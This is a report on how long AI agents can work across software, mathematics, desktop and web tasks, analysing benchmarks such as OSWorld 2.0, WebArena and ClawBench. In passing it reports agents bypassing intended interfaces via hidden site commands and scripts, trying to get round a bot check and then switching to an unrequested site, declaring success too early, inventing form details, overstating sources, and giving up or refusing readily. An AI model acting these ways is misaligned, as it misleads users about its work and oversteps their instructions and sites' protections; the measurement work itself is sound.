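Agents had already finished some much larger software projects by March 2026, including a web browser, a C compiler (which turns source code into a program a computer can run) and a port of a large game. Each would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra concludes from these projects that agents already had horizons of over a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software. METR's estimate for its broader mix of tasks was 12 hours at the time, so the horizon within software varied at least eightfold depending on how precisely the task was specified.

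*The Customer Is the Builder* describes a similar project, the Craft suite, in which coding agents helped produce 12 applications in 12 days of public development. These were early versions, and nobody had verified that they were complete or reliable. They show that agents can produce a lot of software quickly, but measuring a task horizon also requires a standard for deciding whether the work is finished.

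Another difficulty is that a project lasting months may be a collection of shorter tasks. Cotra points out that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. In an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, the parts keep affecting one another, but on a month-long project a team may benefit from writing a design document and giving different parts to different people.

If most long projects divide this way, agents may not need a horizon of months to complete them. Cotra considers an extreme version of the idea, in which agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and written records would replace a shared understanding of the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from knowing things that are never written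 down, and dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that knowledge might itself take two months.

Reliability also matters more when a project has many parts. If a project has ten week-long parts, all of which must succeed, an agent that completes each part 80% of the time will finish the project only about 11% of the time. The odds improve greatly if another agent can have failed parts redone, but that requires a good way to check each part.

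One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A 1,000-hour project that 25 people could finish in a week would count as a one-week task. The usual definition would count it as 1,000 hours, even if no part of it required anyone to keep track of more than a week's work. The proposed measure could make very long software projects easier to compare, but its figures aren't interchangeable with METR's existing horizons, which use one person's working time.

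### Mathematical proofs

Cotra suggests that proving a hard mathematical conjecture may be one of the few tasks that really take a year, because a mathematician may need that long to find the decisive idea. AI models have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Such proofs are hard to place on the same scale as METR's software tasks.

Contest problems fit the scale better because they have time limits, and researchers can time the contestants or estimate how long each problem takes them. METR obtained its mathematics horizons this way in 2025. But contest problems take hours at most, so once a model solves all of them, its results can't show whether its horizon is ten hours or a thousand.

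On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

No person had proved the conjecture, so it has no human time in METR's sense. METR's correction for human failures doesn't help, because it would require dividing by a success rate of zero. The 35 years between the conjecture and the proof don't measure the work either, because many mathematicians thought about the problem during that time, most of them alongside other research, and nobody knows how much longer any of them would have needed.

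The proof is still strong evidence that language models can sustain long reasoning. A single false step can invalidate a whole proof, so the models must have either avoided such errors or found and repaired them. This counts against the idea that language models inevitably become incoherent in any work that would take a person more than a few days.

A list of solved conjectures doesn't establish a horizon of years, even within mathematics, because a horizon depends on failures as well as successes, and the list leaves out the conjectures that models tried and failed to prove. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the usual slope of 0.6, METR's curve would give it a success rate of about 3% on problems that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. Those few successes would get nearly all the attention. Nobody has tested the curve at such lengths, so the 3% is only an illustration.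 A real estimate would need a set of problems chosen in advance, with human completion times and a record of every failure.

A proof checker also makes an unreliable agent more useful. If each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker can identify with little effort. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may make the same mistake every time, but the advantage can still be large.

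Most projects have no equivalent check. Software tests cover only what someone thought to test. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Running that agent 60 times could have produced many programs that passed, and somebody with the physicist's knowledge would still have had to find the correct ones. A project may also depend on a client's changing wishes or on unwritten information, whereas a conjecture's statement stays the same however long the work takes.

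The same ease of checking may explain why horizons in software and mathematics have grown so quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these fields, and a computer can often check the answers. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools, though it had too little older data to rule one out. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

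## Operating a desktop by screenshot and mouse

Agents that operate a desktop from screenshots have a much shorter time horizon than agents that write software or proofs. A rough conversion of benchmark scores gives a horizon of about 15 minutes for the best models in June 2026, and between 40 and 75 minutes for the best models of the following months. In 2024, misplaced clicks contributed to most failures. Agents have since become much better at clicking, and most remaining failures seem to have other causes.

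### The screenshot loop

Suppose an agent has to attach a receipt to an expense claim. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model works out which program is open, what the form already contains and where the attachment button is. It chooses an action, such as clicking that button, and grounds the action by giving screen coordinates. The scaffold moves the pointer there and clicks. It pauses to let the program respond, then takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

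Every step can go wrong. A screenshot omits anything that is further down the page, behind another window, or visible only between two screenshots. The model may misread what is shown, for example by taking the price of one night on a hotel receipt for the total. It may also read the screen correctly but choose the wrong action, such as submitting the claim before attaching the receipt. The model must also locate its target precisely, because a button 20 pixels wide covers about 1% of the width of an ordinary 1,920-pixel screen. Even a well-aimed click misses if the button has moved since the screenshot. If the agent takes the next screenshot before the page updates, it may click again and submit the claim twice.

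These errors matter less if the agent notices them in its next screenshot. A missed click then loses it a few seconds, but if the agent overlooks the miss, it may type the next entry into the wrong field and leave the mistake in the finished claim.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified

The best-known test of desktop work is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, first released in April 2024. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lists 369 tasks, though testers may leave out eight that need manual preparation. METR based its 2025 estimate for desktop work on these tasks, which typically take people about two minutes each.

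XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark. The best agents then scored a little over 40%, and Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the leading models were at about that level. A table by R&D World (2026), compiled from the companies' own documents, gives 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, well above the 72% of tasks that people complete. By August the best agent system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

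Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress, partly because some of the remaining failures aren't the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) checked 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. The scoring program had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%.

### A benchmark of longer workflows

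In June 2026 the same lab published a much harder test, *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and almost 70% take more than an hour. They are long because their steps depend on one another, and none merely repeats an action many times. One workflow is to complete a visa application using a guide, and another is to recreate a video edit from a finished example.

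The agents work on a real desktop with 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks a message arrives partway through and changes the requirements. In others the files lack something essential, and the agent should notice the gap and ask a simulated user, a second language model given only the facts of that task.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, which mostly test the final state of files and accounts. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, weighted by importance. Binary completion requires passing all of them. A language model judges what a program can't, such as whether an edited image looks right, and its judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. The model agreed with people on 98.5% of a sample of these judgements.

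The human times are rougher than METR's. Two people timed each task but recorded ranges, such as 10 to 30 minutes. Yuan and colleagues averaged the midpoints of these ranges. They give no human success rate, so it is unclear how often a skilled person would pass every checkpoint on the first attempt.

The main runs allowed 500 steps, with a three-second pause after each action. Some agents took one action per step, while others could take several before looking at the screen again.

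| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

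The best agent passed more than half of the checkpoints but finished only a fifth of the workflows. Opus 4.8 cost $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed workflow.

Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it batched its actions, taking nearly four between screenshots, compared with 13.9% without batching. If stray clicks were the main cause of its failures, checking the screen less often should have lowered its score. However, batching also lets an agent do more within 500 steps, and about a quarter of Opus 4.7's runs were short of steps or time. Extra steps did not help GPT-5.5, which scored 13% whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500.

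Completion fell with the length of the task:

| Human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents also failed most of the short tasks, which is harder to explain by length. Yuan and colleagues counted a task as easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if five models had an average partial score above 70%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning the average score was below 30%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that METR's findings on task length carry over only partially from software to computer use.

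The 11.1% is imprecise. Only 25 tasks took people less than 45 minutes, so it must represent one task out of nine or two out of 18. The average also appears to include two weak models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, whose partial scores over the whole benchmark were about 22%. If the three stronger models had passed every checkpoint of a task and these two had scored their usual 22%, the average would have been 69%, just too low for the task to count as easy. The 11.1% is therefore weak evidence about the best agents. Their 20 to 24% completion on tasks under 45 minutes is better evidence that short desktop tasks remained hard for them.

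### Five kinds of failure

Yuan and colleagues found five recurring problems in the agents' runs. Agents miss information, act on a screen that has already changed, lack knowledge of specialised software and its files, fail to check their work, and forget what they learned early in a long task.

In the first, a user wants to be reimbursed for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent has to follow the employer's travel policy, find the receipts in an inbox, compare them with bank charges and fill in a claim. The policy gives an account code for each type of expense. The employee number appears only in an older claim, which the user mentions in passing. The receipts are realistic, and one lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99.

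One agent read the account codes around step 9, found the employee number at step 139 and checked the bank charges at step 249. It then wrote a small program to assemble the attachments and submitted the claim at step 492. It had operated five applications without getting stuck, but the claim gave the wrong location for a daily allowance and lacked some images of the evidence. The agent's partial score was 76%. Yuan and colleagues attribute such errors to agents overlooking details, or losing them because they keep them only in a compressed record of their own reasoning. The agent might have caught its errors by comparing the finished claim with the policy, but it treated submitting the claim as the end of the job.

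In the second workflow, the agent must select a suite on a hotel-booking site while a discount pop-up drifts around the screen and blocks its way. The agent reads the page correctly and clicks where the screenshot shows the close button, but by then the pop-up has moved. Thinking longer makes the problem worse, because it gives the pop-up more time to move. Yuan and colleagues consider some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for an agent that works from separate screenshots.

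Two agents nevertheless got past the pop-up. Opus 4.7 reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5, after repeated trouble with the pop-up and unresponsive buttons, searched the site's code, found hidden commands and used them to open the checkout directly, which earned full marks. It also passed a task based on a browser game by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with a constantly changing screen, its best rate on any of the ten challenges the benchmark tracks, but this reflects resourcefulness more than an ability to react in time.

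In the third workflow, the agent has to use FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts, to rebuild a metal support bracket from an engineering drawing. One agent read the dimensions, wrote a script to generate the shape, compared the result with a reference photograph and revised the script twice. After 202 steps, the bracket looked convincing. Its overall size and most of its holes were right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and a U-shaped slot was also wrong. The agent received a partial score of 35%.

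Yuan and colleagues classify this as a failure of domain knowledge, because the agent didn't keep track of which dimension belonged to which feature or how to check it. But misreading a number on the drawing would produce the same wrong cylinder, so the finished bracket alone can't show which mistake the agent made.

### How much the interface matters

Yuan and colleagues conclude from these runs that basic control of the interface is no longer the main obstacle. In their view, agents carry out individual actions well but lose track of the task state. They also found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing mistakes.

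GPT-5.5 labeled the problems in each run, and people checked the labels. A run could have several problems, and a problem didn't necessarily cause a failure.

| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% |
| Drifted from the goal or lost a constraint | 48% | 54% |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83% | 80% |
| Produced a plausible result that wasn't exactly right | 85% | 84% |
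| Possible fault in the scoring or the test environment | 43% | 40% |

Perfect perception would have left most of GPT-5.5's failures in place, and a large share of Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 had no recorded trouble reading the screen in 58 of its 108 runs, and it completed only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among those 58 runs, it failed at least 43 tasks without any recorded visual problem. GPT-5.5 failed at least 72 tasks without one.

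GPT-5.5 had a low rate of visual problems partly because it usually avoided the screen and so had fewer chances to misread it. It relied mainly on code, files or hidden commands in 71% of its runs and made meaningful use of the visible interface in only 27%. Opus 4.7 used the interface in 81% of its runs and had visual trouble more than twice as often. GPT-5.5's results are therefore weaker evidence of how well it operates a desktop by mouse than the benchmark's name suggests.

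Some failures were plainly visual. In one task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out in a gameplay video. Opus 4.7 chose a suitable tool and kept the video's length and frame rate, but at one point it put the black box on the right while the spider was on the left. Elsewhere, its box was so large that it covered much of the background. More steps or a better memory wouldn't have helped much with these errors.

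The benchmark's scores also give limited support to the claim that agents have the most trouble with hidden or changing information. On tasks where the agent must infer unstated information, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50% and completed 19%, both slightly above its averages. Its partial score was lower, at 44%, on tasks that demand precise placement or geometry. Yuan and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from these scores, since an agent may fail a task before it reaches the difficult part. They base their claim instead on checking, for three models, whether each challenge actually stopped the agent.

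Qian's audit also found that, among genuine failures, errors of planning and checking outnumbered those of grounding and execution. But click mistakes are still among the important failures listed in *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), along with actions that don't serve the current goal. *OSWorld-Pro* divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where agents fail. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test.

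Interface problems may matter most on short tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute failures on tasks that people find easy to moving screens and visual checks, and failures on long tasks to lost details and missing verification. If they are right, better vision would raise scores on half-hour tasks but do little for projects of several hours. The benchmark has too few short tasks to test this properly.

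### Converting the scores into horizons

The conversion METR used in 2025 allows a rough comparison with software. If we assume, for illustration, that every task takes the median time and the slope is METR's usual 0.6, Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on two-minute tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 13 minutes, and its 20.6% on 96-minute tasks gives one of about 20 minutes.

It is reassuring that such different scores lead to similar horizons, but the agreement depends on the slope:

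| Assumed slope | Horizon from 83.5% on two-minute tasks | Horizon from 20.6% on 96-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.6 | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1.2 | 5 minutes | 44 minutes |

A slope of about 0.53 and a horizon of about 17 minutes fit both results exactly. That slope is just below the range METR found in software, which is some evidence that success falls with task length about as steeply on the desktop as in software. METR had to assume this in 2025. But this comparison assumes that OSWorld 2.0 differs from the original only in having longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 also added messages that arrive mid-task, missing information and stricter scoring. These changes lower scores too, so the true slope could be gentler than 0.53.

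A further limit of the method is that it predicts more success on shorter tasks than was observed. Opus 4.7's 18.2% with batched actions converts to a horizon of 17 minutes, which predicts success on about 38% of half-hour tasks, but the observed rate for tasks under 45 minutes was only 20%. Part of this discrepancy probably comes from comparing two different runs. The rates by task length combine to about 13% overall, which is much closer to the 13.9% from the run with single actions. That result converts to a horizon of 12 minutes and predicts 31%. For GPT-5.5, the prediction is 29% and the observed rate is 24%.

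With only 25 tasks in the group, differences of this size could be chance, but the decline looks uneven. At a slope of 0.6, making tasks four times longer should cut the odds of success by 70%. Opus 4.7's odds fell by only about a fifth between tasks under 45 minutes and those of 90 to 137 minutes, a roughly fourfold increase in length. They dropped sharply only on tasks longer than that. Either something other than length was limiting agents on the shorter tasks, or the groups are too small to show how success really changes with length.

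The zero success rate in the longest group of tasks doesn't establish a length beyond which agents always fail. An agent with a 12-minute horizon would have about a 7% chance of completing a four-hour task, or roughly one success in 17 attempts, so finding none is quite likely even if success declines smoothly with task length.

Chance also affects the overall scores. With 108 tasks, a completion rate of 20.6% is compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 28%, which would put the horizon between 11 and 32 minutes. No group of tasks reached 50% success, so the horizon is an extrapolation to tasks shorter than most of those in the benchmark.

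Even so, these uncertainties are too small to explain the gap between desktop and software horizons. In February 2026, METR measured a software horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Opus 4.8. That is 36 to 55 times as long as a desktop horizon of 13 to 20 minutes. The same conversion gives 1.4 minutes for the best OSWorld score that Epoch AI reported in 2025, so desktop horizons grew about ninefold in roughly a year. Over a similar period, the software horizon grew seven- to twelvefold, to 12 hours from either 100 minutes (METR's comparison of domains) or roughly one hour (Epoch AI's reading of METR's chart). The ratio between the two horizons therefore shows no clear change.

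### Scores since June 2026

Agents have improved considerably on OSWorld 2.0 since its release. The table combines results from the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, with scores that Steel.dev, an independent tracker, collected from the companies. The horizons use the same rough conversion as before.

| Model | Who ran the test | Binary completion | Partial score | Converted horizon |
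|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | 74 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 65 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% | 58 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | 40 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 31 minutes |
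| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not given | 69.2% | none |

The 72.6% that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not its 20.6%. According to Steel.dev, both OpenAI's score and Google's result for Gemini 4 Argon come from an offline subset of the tasks. Neither result can be converted into a horizon, because that requires the share of tasks the agent finished.

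The other rows aren't strictly comparable either. The benchmark's August release changed some tasks and their grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its test of Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at the same settings, 13 percentage points apart, without explaining the difference. The two runs might have used different releases. Steel.dev has no scores for the newest models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

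The improvement is still too large and too widespread to be only a matter of grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, lists computer use among the areas with the largest gains over the previous model. Agents are also finishing more of what they start. In June, Opus 4.8's completion rate was 38% of its partial score, while Opus 5's is 46% or 57%, depending on the run.

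Speed and cost have also improved. In a simulation of realistic delays, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median human time for the full benchmark is 96 minutes, so agents are no longer obviously slower than people. According to Steel.dev, the company Simular reports that its agent completed 28% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt. That works out at about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of what Opus 4.8 cost in June.

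Software horizons have also grown in the meantime. If the newest models have reached the software horizon of one working week that Faisal reports, that is about 32 to 62 times as long as Opus 5's desktop horizon of 39 to 74 minutes. The ratio is rough because the figures come from different models and the software horizon rests largely on estimated human times. It is close to METR's ratio for early 2025.

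The leaderboards don't break down the newer scores by task length, so they don't show whether agents can now finish workflows of three hours or more, which every model failed in June's breakdown. No workflow in that breakdown takes a person longer than six hours. METR's curve would predict that an agent with a 74-minute horizon succeeds on about 5% of 40-hour desktop projects, but such projects are almost seven times as long as the longest workflow in the benchmark.

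## Browsing and completing tasks on websites

Web agents are far better at finding and combining information, for example to answer an obscure question, than at tasks that change something on a site, such as ordering a product, booking a flight or filing a form. A rough conversion of benchmark scores gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a horizon of about three hours for hard searches but only about two minutes for everyday transactions.

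### WebArena

METR's 2025 estimate for websites came from WebArena. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* from working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, and added a map and an encyclopedia. The copies run on the researchers' own computers, so they stay the same from test to test and don't block bots. The 812 tasks include both finding information, such as when a customer last bought shampoo, and taking actions, such as posting a question in the right forum.

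Agents can work from screenshots, but Zhou and colleagues gave theirs the accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page's DOM that numbers every element. To add an item to the basket, the agent returns the number of the "Add to Cart" button instead of moving a mouse to it.

Five computer science students tried 170 of the tasks, averaging 110 seconds per task and completing 78%. Half of their failures were slips such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14%. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the top reported score rose to 61.7% within about 18 months. If every task takes 110 seconds and the slope is METR's usual 0.6, that score implies a 50% horizon of just over three minutes. This is about 30 times shorter than METR's 100-minute horizon for software. METR's own estimate of the gap is slightly larger, at 40 to 100 times.

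Inaccurate clicks are unlikely to explain failures where agents read pages as text, as METR noted in 2025. Text omits some information, such as page layout, but many early failures had nothing to do with layout. When told to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 55% of the possible tasks. It also struggled with longer versions of familiar tasks. Copying one code repository is easy, for example, but copying all of a company's repositories requires repeating the same few clicks many times.

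The audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* supports this. Of 122 genuine failures, mostly on web benchmarks, only 14% came from execution or grounding errors. The largest category, at 30%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing no results. The reviewers agreed only moderately on causes, so these shares are approximate.

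### Faulty grading and newer scores

Some of WebArena's recorded failures were actually successes, or were failures on tasks that nobody could have passed. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 tasks that three agents had all failed and found faults in the task or its grading in 134 of them. Those 134 were a fifth of all the tasks it considered. Dong, Ma and colleagues found that the scoring program had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 WebArena runs. *Surfer 2* (2025) notes that wrong answers can also pass, because many checks only look for certain words.

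If faulty grading made a fifth of the tasks impossible to pass, a score of 61.7% would mean success on 77% of the rest, and the horizon would rise from three minutes to about seven and a half. The software horizon would still be 13 times as long. A later release, WebArena-Verified, corrects tasks and reference answers.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the newest and a much broader version of the test, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites, including imitations of Slack, Spotify and Airbnb. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol each completed 62.3% of the tasks within a limit of 50 browser actions per task. These scores can't be compared with the older 61.7%, because Kerboua and colleagues discarded any task that a test agent solved at the first attempt.

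Agents did worse when a task involved several sites, such as reading a support ticket on one site and summarising it on a page in another. Opus 5.5 completed 66% of single-site tasks and 55% of multi-site ones, while GPT 6.1 Sol completed 67% and 52%. The choice of scaffold made a bigger difference. On tasks without audio or video, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 47.5% in one scaffold and 26.2% in another.

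Agents still had serious trouble perceiving sound. On tasks that an agent couldn't solve from titles or thumbnails, Opus 5.5 completed 18 of 23 involving video but only 3 of 20 involving audio. It worked from transcripts, which don't convey how a song sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro listened to the audio directly but still completed only 2 of the 20.

### Everyday transactions on live sites

Self-hosted sites leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying skincare products, ordering a meal and applying to rent a flat, across 144 live websites. To avoid placing real orders, they let the agents use each site normally and intercepted only the final request before it reached the site.

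A person first completed each task. The median time was 4 minutes 26 seconds, and nine in ten tasks took less than seven and a half minutes. Agents had a time limit of 30 minutes.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that hit the 30-minute limit without passing | Median length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 10 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 10 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 48.4% | 29 minutes |
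| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 10.5% | 12 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 35.3% | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.9% | 3 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 7.2% | 8 minutes |

There were 68 tasks that no model completed. At a slope of 0.6, Sonnet 4.6's score converts to a horizon of two minutes. Its horizon on the desktop workflows of OSWorld 2.0 is longer, at about six minutes by the same conversion, even though web pages provide text that many desktop programs don't. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

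More time would have helped some models, particularly GLM-5, but most failed runs ended early. GPT-5.4 made a median of four tool calls and sent no request to any website in at least half of its runs. Its 6.5% score therefore reflects how readily it gave up or refused more than how well it can use a website.

Zhang and colleagues read through 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and labelled the causes. Some runs had more than one.

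| Cause | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| A check for bots blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent went round in circles on a changing page | 3 |
| The agent invented details for a form | 2 |

Other models also commonly stopped just short of the end, and for six of the eight, many failures came at the final confirmation page. Developers may have trained models to be careful about spending a user's money, so some of these agents may have been waiting for permission that nobody was there to give. But caution doesn't explain every case. On a skincare site, Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket and went to the checkout, but its run ended halfway through typing the street address.

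In another run, Sonnet 4.6 declared a food order correct, but the order request lacked a required field and would have failed. The task asked for one 20-piece box of chicken nuggets, and the agent chose one. A language model that judged the runs against the human recordings still counted this choice as a mistake, apparently because the person had bought two boxes of ten. The run failed anyway, but the example suggests that the "wrong version of a product" category may include some correct choices. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

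### Obstacles built against automation

Many websites try to block automated visitors. They use CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and they check for signs of automation such as unnaturally regular typing or missing mouse movements. Others require a code sent by email or phone. An agent that fails at one of these barriers might still have been able to do the task itself.

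On the property site Zillow, for instance, GLM-5 encountered a button that visitors must press and hold to prove they are human. It recognised the bot check and tried several ways around it, but failed. The barrier was not the agent's fault, but it then wrongly switched to a different property site, although the task specified Zillow. It submitted nothing there either.

The sample of Sonnet 4.6's failures gives a rough estimate of how much these obstacles matter. If bot checks caused 8 in 26 of all its failures, excluding those tasks would raise its success rate from 33% to 42% and its horizon from two minutes to three. Excluding the login failures as well would raise them to at most 50% and about four and a half minutes. Those figures are probably too high, because in at least one of the login cases the agent entered an email address and then stopped. These obstacles may have halved the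 measured horizon, but they don't explain most of the gap between it and the horizon for software.

Blocked sites seem to matter less on other tests. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 20 of the 300 tasks in a test called Online-Mind2Web because they used nine sites that blocked its agents. One agent's score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. On another test, WebVoyager, removing 107 blocked, impossible or outdated tasks raised the same agent's score from 60.3% to 69.2%. Blocking may affect ClawBench more because its tasks involve accounts and purchases, which sites have more reason to protect.

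Whether to count blocked tasks as failures depends on the purpose of the measurement. They matter to someone who wants a flight booked, but a comparison of agents' skill across domains should leave them out or use self-hosted sites. An agent can also avoid some barriers if a site offers an official API.

### Searching for hours

BrowseComp, which OpenAI researchers released in 2025, tests only the ability to find information. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how they wrote the 1,266 questions. The writer of each question started with a fact and added clues until no other answer fit, then checked that five simple searches didn't reveal it. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder. Every answer is short and easy to check.

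People find these questions hard. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), trained annotators with a search engine solved 30% of them, even though they had to try for at least two hours before giving up on a question. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), people solved 22% of similar questions within two hours and gave up on the rest.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra answered 91.5% of these questions, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. Because 70% of human attempts failed after at least two hours, METR's correction for human failures puts the human time at nearly five hours or more. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on these questions is therefore close to five hours or longer, but its score is too near 100% to show how much longer. The conversion from score to horizon gives anything from 18 hours to over 1,000 for slopes between 0.3 and 1.2.

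The scores also overstate how well agents search, because models already know many of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* found that one model could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools when given four attempts at each. It then tested models on 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. People found these about as hard as the originals and solved 31%, but the models' scores fell by 14 to 36 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 69.3% to 41.4%.

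These fresh questions give a better estimate of the horizon, partly because the slope matters less when the score is near 50%. Sonnet 4.6's score of 41.4% converts to a horizon of about three hours, or between two and three and a half hours at the other slopes. The three-hour estimate is 90 times its horizon on ClawBench.

The human times lengthen the horizon for searching in two ways. *LiveBrowseComp* excluded any question that one of three people solved within half an hour, which left questions that are slow for humans, and the correction for human failures then more than doubles their length. If each question counted as two hours, the horizon would be 80 minutes. That is still 18 times the highest estimate for ClawBench, which is four and a half minutes with bot checks and logins excluded. The same model does far better when it only has to find something, but its tools also differed. *LiveBrowseComp*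 gave it a search engine and a page-fetching program, whereas on ClawBench it had to operate a browser.

### Why searching suits agents

Most of what a searcher needs is text, and an agent can read a long page in seconds where a person might take several minutes. It can also try dozens of queries without tiring. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which uses Korean questions, people had 30 minutes per question and ran out of time on 44 of 60. They solved 9, while GPT-5.5 solved 26.

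Mistakes are also easy to recover from in a search. An agent that follows a useless link can go back and try another without having changed anything on the web. On a shopping site, an overlooked mistake in the basket or the address goes into the order. A transaction also requires every field to be right, whereas a search needs only one good route to the answer, and the agent can check a candidate answer against the clues before submitting it.

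Agents still search badly in some ways that don't involve seeing or clicking. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s tests, more than half of their queries were based on their own guesses rather than on anything they had found. When the models examined retrieved a page that supported the correct answer, they used it less than a third of the time. With all such pages removed, six models answered an average of 6% of questions correctly, compared with 26% when they couldn't search at all, because unhelpful results led them to abandon answers they already knew.

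These weaknesses matter more when the result is a report or a plan instead of a short fact. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested agents on 77 practical tasks on the live web and checked the finished work against the pages it cited. The best agent passed 55%. High-scoring agents most often lost points for claiming more than their sources supported, an error that is harder to make in a short, checkable answer.

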